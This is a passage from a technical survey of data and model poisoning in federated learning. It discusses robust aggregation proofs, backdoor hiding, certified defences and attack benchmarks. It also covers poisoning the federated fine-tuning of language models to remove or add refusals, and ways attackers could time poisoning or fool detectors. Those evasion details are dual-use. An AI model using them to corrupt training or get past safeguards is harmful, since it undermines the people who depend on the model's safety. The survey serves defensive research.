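where a and c are learned from the examples and σ turns the result into a probability that the client is malicious. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight. With 30% of clients malicious, the three versions of this defence brought the judged score back to between 66% and 77%.

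This is compatible with the earlier finding. Ye and colleagues compared updates with one another at the end of training, without examples of malicious updates. Tao and colleagues' classifier has such examples, and it is most reliable early on because the updates change in character as training proceeds. Two of its three versions therefore fix each client's weight after the early rounds. An attacker who knew this could behave honestly until the weights are fixed and start poisoning afterwards, which is also when label flipping did lasting damage.

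The remaining version avoids the problem by having every client train a separate copy of the LoRA parameters, used only for detection. This works against a data poisoner, whose software still follows the training protocol, but a model poisoner could train the detection copy on harmless data and the real one on any data.

### Repairing the model, or filtering the data

Ye and colleagues' repair does not require the server to identify malicious clients. After the last round, the server fine-tunes the finished model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, a mix of ordinary answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. Examples from another language model worked best, raising the judged score above that of the unattacked model. The method also worked with 50 and 100 clients, with judged scores of 81% and 82%. Because the server needs only the finished model, the repair is compatible with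 secure aggregation, unlike Krum or the median.

The repair's success depends on the server knowing what to fix. Here the attackers wanted the model to comply with openly harmful requests, and the repair taught it to refuse them. The attackers did not try to hide the change behind a trigger or, as *Neurotoxin* did with its backdoors, to make it survive further training.

An attacker can also try to make a model refuse too often. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients train on refusals about a chosen topic until the shared model refuses to discuss it. The refusal rate rose with the share of malicious clients. To repair the model, the server's operator would first have to identify the topic, and would then need examples of good answers about it.

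Honest clients can also poison a model, because the private messages they train on contain abuse and dangerous advice. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this unintended data poisoning in *FedDetox*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that had already learned to refuse harmful requests, with ten clients and about 16,000 examples, 40% of them harmful. An automated search for prompts that bypass the model's refusals then succeeded 77% of the time.

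The experiment probably overstates the danger of accidental poisoning. Its training method uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and in the harmful examples the harmful answer was marked as better, which is label flipping. People's private messages don't come with such marks.

Zhu and colleagues propose a filter that runs on the client's device. They trained a classifier with 25 million parameters to imitate a safety model with eight billion, which would be too large for a phone. When the classifier flags a request, the software makes a standard refusal the preferred answer and the original answer the rejected one, so the example teaches the model to refuse. With the filter, openly harmful requests succeeded 14% of the time. The 77% figure comes from a different test, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the filter helped.

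The filter is a small classifier that runs on the client, so the server never has to see the private text. Honest clients have no reason to switch it off. An attacker who controls only the training data cannot switch it off and would have to find harmful examples that the classifier misses, but one who controls the client software can remove it.

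## What mathematical guarantees cover

A filter or aggregation rule that stops every known attack may still fail against the next one. A proven guarantee can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, because it holds whatever the malicious clients send. But it depends on assumptions about the honest clients and the model, and it may be weaker than an organiser wants.

### What the proof for Krum establishes

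Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose average is the true gradient g. The clients' data must therefore be IID. Each client also sends a single gradient per round, whereas clients in Federated Averaging usually take several training steps. With n clients, at most f of them malicious, the guarantee needs two conditions:

n ≥ 2f + 3 and η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

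where

η = √( 2 [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] )

If d is the number of parameters and σ is the typical random error in one parameter of an honest update, the typical error of the whole update is √d · σ.

Krum scores each update by its distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. Up to f of those neighbours may be malicious, so the first condition, n ≥ 2f + 3, ensures that at least one comes from an honest client.

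If Krum picks a malicious update, that update's score is no higher than any honest client's. Each honest client's score leaves out the f + 1 updates farthest from its own. At least one of these is honest, so every malicious update the score counts is at least as close as that honest one. Distances between honest updates therefore limit how far the chosen update can be from the honest ones. On average, Krum's output lies within η√dσ of the true gradient, and if the gradient is longer than that, training moves in a useful direction.

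The gradient shrinks as training approaches its goal, but the random error may not. Once the gradient is shorter than η√dσ, attackers can disguise their contributions as random error and steer the model. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem to mean that the model almost surely reaches a region where the loss is "almost flat", which may surround a poor model as well as a good one. Proofs for ordinary training on one computer have the same weakness when the model is a neural network.

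The second condition is hard to meet. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, η is about 36. If the error in an honest update is as large as the gradient itself, each client must make its batches about 1,300 times as large to meet the condition.

Privacy noise makes this condition even harder to meet. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* restates it for clients that add such noise. In the earlier example, each client clipped its update to a length of 1 and added noise with a length of about 500. With ten clients and one attacker, η is 4.8, so the gradient would have to be longer than 2,400, which clipping makes impossible.

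Later proofs relax the condition. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether η could be smaller. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a bound implying that it can, for a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour. The squared distance between this version's output and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average, with κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). The honest average is correct on average, so √κ can replace η in the second condition.

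| Clients | Malicious | η from 2017 | √κ from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 36 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 330 | 2.8 |

The gradient must still be longer than the error of a typical honest update, but the required length no longer grows with the number of clients.

Multi-Krum averages the q updates with the best scores. Blanchard and colleagues proved a guarantee for a slower method that runs Krum repeatedly, but not for Multi-Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, present the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. They also improve the bounds for Krum and show that Multi-Krum's bounds are never worse than Krum's.

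Their claim that no guarantee existed before needs a qualification, because *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved one for a slight variant of Multi-Krum. Its bound is a multiple of the largest distance between two honest updates. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, that multiple is 2.15 when the server keeps one update, but only 0.54 when it averages the best 80.

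### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin and colleagues ask how close training gets to the best possible parameters. Suppose each of n clients holds N examples, all drawn from the same distribution, and a fraction α of the clients is malicious. For the median, leaving out constants and logarithms, the final distance is at most about

α/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N

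The first term is the error that attackers add. A gradient computed from N examples has a random error of about 1/√N, and attackers can exploit that error in proportion to their share of clients. The second term is the error that remains with nN examples in total, even without an attack. The third arises because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. The next table shows the three terms when 10% of clients are malicious.

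| Clients | Examples per client | Attack | Limited data | Lopsidedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Recruiting more clients reduces only the second term. The attack term falls only if each client has more data or a smaller share of clients is malicious. This is a problem when the clients are phones that hold a few dozen examples each.

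The trimmed mean avoids the third term, but it requires a stronger assumption that extreme gradients are rare, and an upper limit on the share of malicious clients to decide how much to trim. Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the first two terms by more than constant and logarithmic factors, so the trimmed mean's error bound is close to the best possible. The median's is too if each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients.

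These rates apply to strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. For neural network losses, the theorems guarantee only that the gradient is small in at least one round.

### An accurate model with one wrong answer

A convergence proof concerns the average loss over all inputs, so it does not rule out the 2019 attack that made a model misclassify a picture of a sandal. If one in 10,000 inputs is a badly misclassified picture with a loss of 4.6, it adds less than 0.0005 to the average. The rare inputs that Wang and colleagues used for their backdoors add even less.

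With a strongly convex loss, the guarantee could still prevent the sandal from being mislabelled, because final parameters very close to the best ones must give similar scores for every ordinary picture. This doesn't hold for a neural network, where many different parameter settings have a small gradient, including some that mislabel the sandal. Training can end at any of these settings and still satisfy the guarantee.

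### A million parameters

In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), El Mhamdi and colleagues, including two of Krum's inventors, identify a weakness in rules that compare whole updates by distance. Suppose honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters. The distance between two of them is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is 0.01 × √1,000,000, or 10. An attacker can copy an honest update and shift a single parameter by 10. The distance between the two updates is then also 10, although the shifted parameter differs by 1,000 times the usual amount.

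Bulyan's trimming step limits each parameter separately. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, where n is the number of clients and f the number of attackers, so with 100 clients it tolerates up to 24 attackers, compared with 48 for Krum.

This leaves the opposite weakness, which *A Little Is Enough* exploited. Shifting each of the million parameters by only 0.01 again gives a distance of 10.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean with the best achievable, assuming only a limit on how much honest gradients vary in any direction. Their error is larger by a factor of √d, where d is the number of model parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that factor is 1,000. The paper proposes estimators that avoid this factor.

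The simple error rates above also hide the number of parameters. The median theorem for strongly convex losses requires

α + √( d · log(1 + nNLD) / (n(1 − α)) ) + 0.47 S/√N < 1/2

where L and D measure the smoothness of the loss and the size of the parameter space, and S measures lopsidedness. The square root alone must be below one half, so the number of clients has to exceed four times the number of parameters, multiplied by the logarithm. Even if the logarithm were only 1, the network with 1,663,370 parameters mentioned at the start would need more than 6.6 million clients in every round. The trimmed-mean theorem has no such requirement, but its error bound is proportional to d, which makes it useless for a network of this size.

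The rules can still work where the theorems do not apply. Yin and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with 40 clients, 5% of which had flipped labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. Such a classifier has nearly 8,000 parameters, far too many for the median theorem to apply with 40 clients. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one crude attack, and the theorem does not guarantee similar results against others.

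### When honest clients disagree

With non-IID data, a server may be unable to tell an honest minority from a group of attackers. Zawad and colleagues note that honest clients with skewed data overfit to it, so their updates can look like those of compromised clients. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, ten honest clients held correctly labelled pictures of the Southwest planes that the attacker labelled as trucks. Krum never selected any of these clients, and Multi-Krum did so only when several took part in the same round.

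Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in their 2020 paper on bucketing that no aggregation rule can always recover the honest clients' exact average when those clients' data differ. Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 clients send 0 for a parameter and the other ten send 1. The correct average is 0.1 if all 100 are honest and 0 if the ten are malicious. The server receives the same numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, so it will be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

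In general, if δ is the malicious share of clients and ζ² is the average squared distance of honest clients' gradients from their mean, the squared error is at least of the order of δζ². More examples per client do not remove this error, because it comes from real differences between clients. A server could remove it only with outside information, such as trusted data or knowledge of who the ten clients are.

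Many rules do much worse than this lower bound. Suppose all clients are honest, and 60% send 0 while 40% send 1. The correct average is 0.4, but the median is 0, and Krum also picks 0 because most updates are 0. The bound for Krum in *Fixing by Mixing* reflects this, since κ is 6 even with no attackers.

Bucketing reduces the problem by having the server shuffle the updates in each round, average them in small groups and apply a robust rule to the averages. In the last example, with groups of two, about 36% of the averages are 0, 48% are 0.5 and 16% are 1. The median is now 0.5, so the error falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

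The drawback of bucketing is that one malicious client can corrupt the average of its whole group. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, groups of two give 50 averages, of which attackers may control 20. Groups of three give about 33 averages, and 20 is then a majority. Bucketing therefore works best when there are few attackers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that, under those conditions, suitable robust rules with bucketing reach an error of the same order as the lower bound.

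Momentum addresses random error rather than lasting differences between clients. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), the same three researchers showed that small shifts repeated over many rounds can defeat rules that treat every round separately. The remedy is for each client to send a running average of its gradients,

mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient in round t. If the random errors are independent between rounds, they largely cancel, and their standard deviation falls to about 23% of its former size. In the earlier example with nine honest clients and two attackers, momentum would reduce the standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.11 and the shift in the median from 0.15 to about 0.03.

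Momentum cannot reduce differences between clients' gradients caused by non-IID data, because these differences point the same way in every round. It also suits hospitals better than phones, because a phone that takes part once in a thousand rounds has no recent gradients to average.

### Backdoors and the difficulty of finding them

Wang and colleagues prove theorems about why backdoors are hard to prevent or detect. The first theorem applies to fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. It connects backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model get them wrong.

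Suppose that changes of length at most ε are enough to make the model misclassify every input in the attacker's set. Then an attacker can produce the same errors on the unaltered inputs by changing one layer of the network, without changing any answer on the ordinary data. The change to that layer has a size of at most

ε · √|D| / ρ

where |D| is the number of inputs in the attacker's set and ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to different inputs are. With ε = 0.1, 100 inputs and ρ = 2, the bound is 0.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which remains an unsolved problem.

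The theorem requires the layer's responses to all the inputs, ordinary and malicious, to be linearly independent, so the layer must have at least as many units as there are inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, but the last layers of the network that Wang and colleagues trained on it have 512 units. The theorem also proves only that a harmful change exists. The change still has to survive averaging and any defence the server uses.

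Another result, on detection, is that checking whether a ReLU network agrees with a function that supplies the correct answers is NP-hard when the check must cover every possible input. This means that no known method is fast in all cases. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless the puzzle has a solution, so finding an input with a non-zero output amounts to solving the puzzle.

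This worst-case result concerns a stricter task than most defenders face. Any disagreement counts as a backdoor, even an ordinary mistake, and the result also covers networks built to encode difficult puzzles. A detector could fail in those cases and still find most of the backdoors that real attackers plant.

Their last result is that a backdoor can occupy such a small part of the input space that a gradient-based search is very unlikely to find it. The printed proof contains a mistake. It assumes that each input's coordinates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and places the backdoor where their average is at least 1/2. By symmetry, that region contains half of all inputs, not an exponentially small share.

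The argument works if the threshold is raised to 3/4. The probability that k independent input values average at least 3/4 is at most e^(−k/8). For a small colour picture with 3,072 values, this bound is e^(−384), which is practically zero. Outside the region where the average is that high, the clean and backdoored functions are identical and flat, so gradients don't help locate the backdoor. However, the proof uses a backdoor constructed by hand for uniformly distributed inputs, and it does not show that backdoors planted through federated training are equally well hidden.

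### Certificates for individual predictions

Unlike the convergence theorems for neural networks, certified defences give guarantees for individual test inputs. A certificate guarantees that the model's answer for an input would be the same with up to m malicious clients as with none. If the model correctly labels a sandal without an attack and that answer is certified, up to m malicious clients cannot make the model label it a sneaker.

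Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, obtain such certificates by training many global models, each on a random group of k clients, and letting the models vote. A malicious client can affect only the models whose groups include it. If there are n clients in total, the share of possible groups with no malicious client is

q = C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

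where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. Attackers can change at most a share 1 − q of the votes. Each changed vote can take one from the leading label and give one to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if the leader's margin exceeds 2(1 − q).

With 1,000 clients, 20 of them malicious, about 82% of the possible groups of ten contain no malicious client. The leading label then needs a margin of about 37 percentage points, for example 69% against 31%. The certificate holds whatever updates the malicious clients send, and it does not require IID data. In practice, the server trains only a sample of the possible groups, which adds a small chance that a certificate is wrong.

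Larger groups would make each model more accurate, but more models would include a malicious client. With groups of 100, about 88% of them would, and no certificate would be possible. The server therefore has to keep groups small, which loses much of the benefit of pooling data, and it has to train and store many models. Cao, Jia and Gong report a certified accuracy of 88% on MNIST with 20 malicious clients among 1,000. Certified accuracy counts only the test pictures that the ensemble classifies correctly and can certify, so accuracy under a real attack may be higher. Ordinary training without an attack reached about 95% in the MNIST experiments described earlier.

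*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) needs only one training run. In each round, the server limits the norm of the global model's parameter vector and adds random noise to the parameters. To classify an input, it takes a vote among many noisy copies of the final model.

The vote can give the same answer for a clean model and a poisoned one if their parameters differ only slightly. In a simplified version of the calculation, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the leading answer gets 99% of the votes. That answer stays the same if the attack moves the model's parameters by a Euclidean distance of less than about 0.023. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the model less accurate.

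It remains to prove that the attack moves the parameters no farther than this. *CRFL* does so by assuming limits on the attack, including the number of malicious clients, how much they alter their training data and how far they scale their updates. Its certificates therefore cover backdoors within those limits, not arbitrary updates. Its tests use logistic regression, not deep networks.

The ensemble's certificates are broader but become impractical when attackers make up a large share of the clients. If one of ten hospitals is dishonest and each model trains on three hospitals, 30% of the models are exposed and the leading label needs a margin of more than 60 percentage points. If each model trains on five, half the models are exposed and no certificate is possible, so each model has to train on fewer than half of the hospitals.

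## Taxonomies and benchmarks of attacks and defences

Where no proof applies, an organiser has to decide which attacks to prepare for. Several groups have catalogued attacks, which could help, and two have tested many attacks and defences against one another under the same conditions. The catalogues differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests, and the two sets of tests gave conflicting results about which defences work.

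### Goal, knowledge and access

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attacker by seven properties, each with two options. Three concern its goal. The attacker may want to cause errors without disturbing the service (an integrity violation) or to spoil the service for its users (an availability violation). It may target certain inputs or all of them, and it may want one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. Two properties concern its knowledge. The attacker may or may not see the global model, and it may see honest clients' data or only that of its own clients. The last two concern its access. The attacker can alter updates or only data, and it can poison its clients once, before training starts, or keep adapting the attack during training.

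Seven binary choices give 128 possible threat models. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only untargeted attacks, which fixes the three choices that describe the attacker's goal. They also consider it unrealistic for an attacker to see every client's data, so they exclude that case, which fixes a fourth choice. The remaining three choices give eight threat models.

| Attacker alters | Sees the model | Timing | Verdict |
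|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | No | Once | Invalid, because whoever controls the software can see the model |
| Updates | No | Repeated | Invalid for the same reason |
| Updates | Yes | Once | Unreasonable, because this attacker could keep adapting |
| Updates | Yes | Repeated | Practical |
| Data | No | Once | Practical |
| Data | No | Repeated | Impractical, because the attacker has nothing to adapt to |
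| Data | Yes | Once | Unreasonable, because an attacker who broke in to see the model could alter updates |
| Data | Yes | Repeated | Unreasonable for the same reason |

(The paper's text and its table give the two practical models different numbers.)

This reasoning fits phones best. A phone keeps the model in training separate from the one its keyboard uses, so an owner never sees the model in training without breaking into the device. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the same of organisations. At a hospital, however, a staff member might be able to read the model file and edit patient records but not change the training software. That person could see the model but alter only data, a combination the table rules out.

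An attacker can also time its poisoning without seeing the model, for instance by waiting until a defence like that of Tao and colleagues has fixed each client's weight.

None of the seven choices covers how many clients the attacker controls, so an attacker with one phone among a million can fall in the same row as an attacker with one hospital among ten. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat this number separately, and their conclusions about production systems depend heavily on it.

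### The stage of the attack

*SoK* (Zhang et al.) sorts attacks by the point at which they enter a client's work. Data poisoning happens before training. Model poisoning can happen at three stages. In a training-time attack, the client changes how it trains, for example by using a different loss function or learning rate. In a post-training attack, it trains normally and then alters the result without information from other clients, for example by reversing the signs of its update. In an update-time attack, it also uses what it knows about other clients' updates. Hybrid attacks combine poisoned data with a change at a later stage.

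Zhang and colleagues' scheme is an unreliable guide to what an attacker must know. They describe update-time attacks as omniscient and include *A Little Is Enough* among them, but that attack requires only the data of the clients the attacker controls. An organiser who relied on the label might wrongly think that hiding honest clients' updates would stop the attack.

### Broader catalogues

Avent and colleagues list five properties of an attacker: how it gets into the system, how much of the model it can inspect, whether malicious clients collude, how often they take part, and whether the attack can change during training. For the second property, they include a middle case in which the attacker has seen only an out-of-date copy of the model, such as a phone that took part in one round some time ago. The yes-or-no column in the table above has no entry for this case.

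In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) present the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy for machine learning in general, which they intend as a common language for future standards and guidance. For systems that make predictions, NIST distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model, and from attacks on privacy. For generative systems, it adds misuse. The taxonomy includes federated learning as one of several learning methods, such as reinforcement learning. Slides by Vassilev list what an attacker may control or reach, including the training set, the model, the source code and the ability to send queries.

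The 2025 survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, which draws on more than 200 papers, classifies each attack by whether it is targeted, whether it happens during training or use, what the attacker intends, whether the attacker is an insider, and whether the attack needs continuous participation or a single action.

An older survey, *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), divides attacks more simply into Byzantine attacks, which keep the model from converging, and model poisoning attacks, which make it misinterpret some inputs.

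The table shows how each scheme classifies two attacks from earlier sections, Bhagoji and colleagues' single-client attack with the sandal and Tolpegin and colleagues' label flipping. Some schemes' sources do not classify both attacks, so some entries are inferred from the scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | The sandal attack | Dogs relabelled as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Alters updates, sees the model, repeated | Alters data, doesn't see the model, once |
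| Zhang and colleagues | Hybrid | Data poisoning |
| Avent and colleagues | Model poisoning, no collusion, adapts during training | Data poisoning, fixed in advance |
| NIST | Poisoning, with control of the model | Poisoning, with control of the training set |
| Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Model poisoning: targeted, insider, continuous | Data poisoning: targeted, insider or outsider, continuous |
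| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |

### Where the labels mislead

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues classify attacks by their effect, so their scheme does not distinguish an attack that requires taking over the client's software from one that only requires mislabelling photos. They also use "Byzantine" broadly enough to include honest clients whose data merely differ from everyone else's.

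Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list data and model poisoning separately in their survey's table of attacks, but their definition of data poisoning includes altering the parameters a client sends, which most other papers would count as model poisoning. They also list every kind of poisoning as continuous, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one malicious client in one round to poison a model. They warn that the table gives only the most typical form of each attack.

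The same table lists the Sybil attack, in which one attacker runs many fake clients, next to data and model poisoning. The fake clients must still poison the data or the model, and the survey notes that the Sybil attack isn't strictly a poisoning attack. In an experiment the survey cites, two fake clients caused the global model to label 96.2% of the 1s in MNIST as 7s.

Even the careful scheme of Shejwalkar and colleagues classifies the sandal attack inconsistently. In their text, an integrity violation avoids disrupting normal service, which fits an attack on one picture. In their table, an integrity violation involves an input the attacker has crafted, and an error on an unmodified input counts as an availability violation. The sandal picture was unmodified, so the attack is an integrity violation by the text's definition but an availability violation by the table's.

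"Label flipping" covers both targeted and untargeted attacks. Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled examples of one class as another, which is a targeted attack. Fang and colleagues replaced every label y with C − 1 − y, where C is the number of classes, so with ten classes 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. This lowers accuracy across classes, so Shejwalkar and colleagues treat label flipping as untargeted. An organiser who reads that a defence "stops label flipping" needs to ask which version its designers tested.

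### The FLPoison benchmark

Catalogues can show which combinations are untested, but not how much damage each attack does. Zhang and colleagues therefore built FLPoison, a shared test bed, and ran 15 attacks against 17 defences. They tested each pair on two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), with two training algorithms and both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 settings.

Each client trains for one local pass before sending its update in FedSGD, and for five in FedOpt. With Zhang and colleagues' server setting, FedOpt is equivalent to Federated Averaging with all clients weighted equally. For the non-IID data, they drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.5. A smaller α would have made the mixes differ more between clients.

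All clients take part in every round. The tests that vary the share of attackers use 50 clients, so the setting resembles a consortium of organisations more than a population of phones.

Zhang and colleagues report results under the misleading headings "model poisoning" and "data poisoning". The first group contains eight untargeted attacks, which they score by how much accuracy the model keeps. The second contains seven attacks that plant specific errors or backdoors, which they score mainly by attack success rate. By their own taxonomy, only two of those seven are pure data poisoning, and the other five are hybrids that also manipulate training or the update. The benchmark's two groups therefore differ more in the attacker's goal than in the route of attack.

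### Crude attacks near the top

The next table gives the model's accuracy under each untargeted attack, averaged over the defences, the two algorithms, and IID and non-IID data.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| Fang and colleagues | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| *Fall of Empires* | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 57.6% | 70.1% |
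| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Mimic | 93.7% | 65.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that random noise, sign flipping and the attack by Fang and colleagues are the most effective overall. The results for random noise and sign flipping are surprising because these are the crudest attacks in the set, and Zhang and colleagues themselves say that Krum, the median and similar rules can stop them.

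Averaging over defences helps explain this. Suppose one attack reduces accuracy to 10% under half of the defences and leaves it at 90% under the rest, while a second reduces it to 60% under all of them. The first looks stronger because its average accuracy is lower, at 50%. But the second is the greater threat to an organiser who has already chosen a defence that stops the first.

*A Little Is Enough* has little effect on CIFAR-10 in this benchmark, although Baruch and colleagues reported large losses on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula that sets z, the size of the shift. For 10 attackers among 50 clients, their version of the formula gives a z of about 0.25. Baruch and colleagues used a z of 1 with the same share of attackers, so the benchmark probably tested a much weaker version of the attack.

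Among attacks that plant errors, the simplest, BadNets, did best. In BadNets, a client adds a small mark to some of its training images, gives them the attacker's label and trains as usual. Its average success rate was 73% on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10. Splitting the mark among several clients, as Xie and colleagues proposed, gave 40% and 63%, even though all the malicious clients took part in every round.

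The 2019 single-client method reached 43% on MNIST but only 5% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute such weak results to settings, such as the boosting factor, that need adjusting for each dataset and algorithm. The ranking therefore partly measures how well attacks work without tuning. The paper also mistakenly describes the method's targets as images with a trigger. If the tests used such images, the scores are for a task the method was not designed for.

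### Defences against both goals

No defence ranked first on every measure. The table shows averages over the attacks in each group. A good defence has high values in the first two columns and low values in the last two.

| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, MNIST | The same, CIFAR-10 | Success of planted errors, MNIST | The same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
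| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |

DnC ("divide and conquer") takes a random sample of the parameters, finds the direction in which the updates vary most, and drops the updates that lie farthest along it. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to their median length and adds noise.

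FLTrust has the best figures on MNIST for both goals and the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, but nearly half of the planted errors on CIFAR-10 still succeed. In these tests, its server also holds clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which many organisers don't have. FLAME performs the most consistently of the defences that don't need such data. Krum and Multi-Krum are excellent at keeping planted errors out of the CIFAR-10 model, but on MNIST they lose more accuracy to untargeted attacks than plain averaging does.

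These results show that the taxonomy's division of defences by original purpose is a poor guide to what each defence will stop. Zhang and colleagues list 11 defences against model poisoning and six against data poisoning. But four of the five that did best against planted errors, including Krum and Multi-Krum, come from the model-poisoning list.

To combine accuracy and attack success in one number, the paper defines a score for defences against planted errors:

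(accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack) + 1 − attack success rate

A perfect defence would score 2. FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75, the best result under either algorithm. A defence can get that score by keeping 95% of the original accuracy and letting 20% of the planted errors through, or by stopping every planted error but losing a quarter of the accuracy. Few organisers would consider these outcomes equally good.

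Bucketing did worse than plain averaging on all four measures, which needs explaining because the method has a proof behind it. Zhang and colleagues combined it with Krum, and they state that this combination needs more than 2f + 2 groups to tolerate f attackers. Pairing 50 clients gives 25 groups, enough to tolerate at most 11 attackers.

A common test can also reveal long running times that are easy to overlook in a paper about one method. On MNIST, the median, Krum and most similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, a backdoor detector that runs each client's model on up to 20,000 random inputs, took about 1.7 million times as long. Among attacks, Fang and colleagues' took 97 times as long as normal training, which would be a problem for a phone that has to return its update before the round closes.

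### What uneven data changes

Non-IID data made every defence worse at preserving accuracy against untargeted attacks. Five defences kept an average accuracy of about 80% or more with IID data, but only FLTrust did with non-IID data, followed by DnC and norm clipping at around 66%. Some of this loss occurs even without an attack. In the FedSGD tests on CIFAR-10, for example, average accuracy with no attack fell from 74.7% to 63.0%.

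The effects of Min-Sum and Min-Max changed the most between IID and non-IID data, because these attacks can shift malicious updates further when honest updates lie farther apart. On MNIST, average accuracy under Min-Sum was about 90% with IID data but only about 25% with non-IID data. In the FedOpt tests on CIFAR-10, however, moving to non-IID data lowered accuracy under Min-Sum only from 73.9% to 71.3%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

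Zhang and colleagues also say that sign flipping is less effective with non-IID data because its disturbance no longer affects all clients in the same way. But in their MNIST results, accuracy under sign flipping was lower with non-IID data than with IID data, at 42.3% versus 51.5% under FedSGD and 56.6% versus 81.4% under FedOpt.

Non-IID data had no consistent effect on backdoor attacks. In the FedSGD tests on MNIST, it raised the success rate of BadNets from 50% to 90% but lowered that of the split-trigger attack from 45% to 18%. The defences still did worse overall, with the best combined score falling from about 1.8 to about 1.6.

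Untargeted attacks did more damage under FedSGD, while most planted errors succeeded more often under FedOpt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FedOpt's several local passes give an attacker time to embed an error and make the statistics of honest updates more stable. But the FedOpt clients also trained more in total (on MNIST, 500 rounds of five passes, against 500 single passes under FedSGD), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sending updates less often.

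### A later benchmark with different results

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) focuses on backdoors, and only some clients take part in each round. Its CIFAR-10 tests use 100 clients, with ten per round. Its tests on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, use 3,550 clients, with 30 per round. Each FEMNIST client holds one person's handwriting, so the data are naturally non-IID. The attacker controls 10% of clients and poisons 20 of every 64 training examples, starting after the model has converged and continuing for 300 rounds. The software also handles text, though the main results concern images.

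On CIFAR-10, a backdoor triggered by a fixed mark had a success rate of 84.2% with FLAME, compared with 58.2% with plain averaging. Only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME removed were malicious, a smaller share than random removal would have given, since at least one in ten updates in those rounds was malicious.

The reversal is hard to explain with confidence because the two benchmarks differ in many conditions, and neither group varied these one at a time. Every malicious client takes part in every round in FLPoison, while a round in BackFed has one malicious client on average. With a single attacker among ten clients with uneven data, the client whose update points in an unusual direction may well be an honest one. Dao and colleagues also started their attacks late and used a lower server learning rate for defences that have one.

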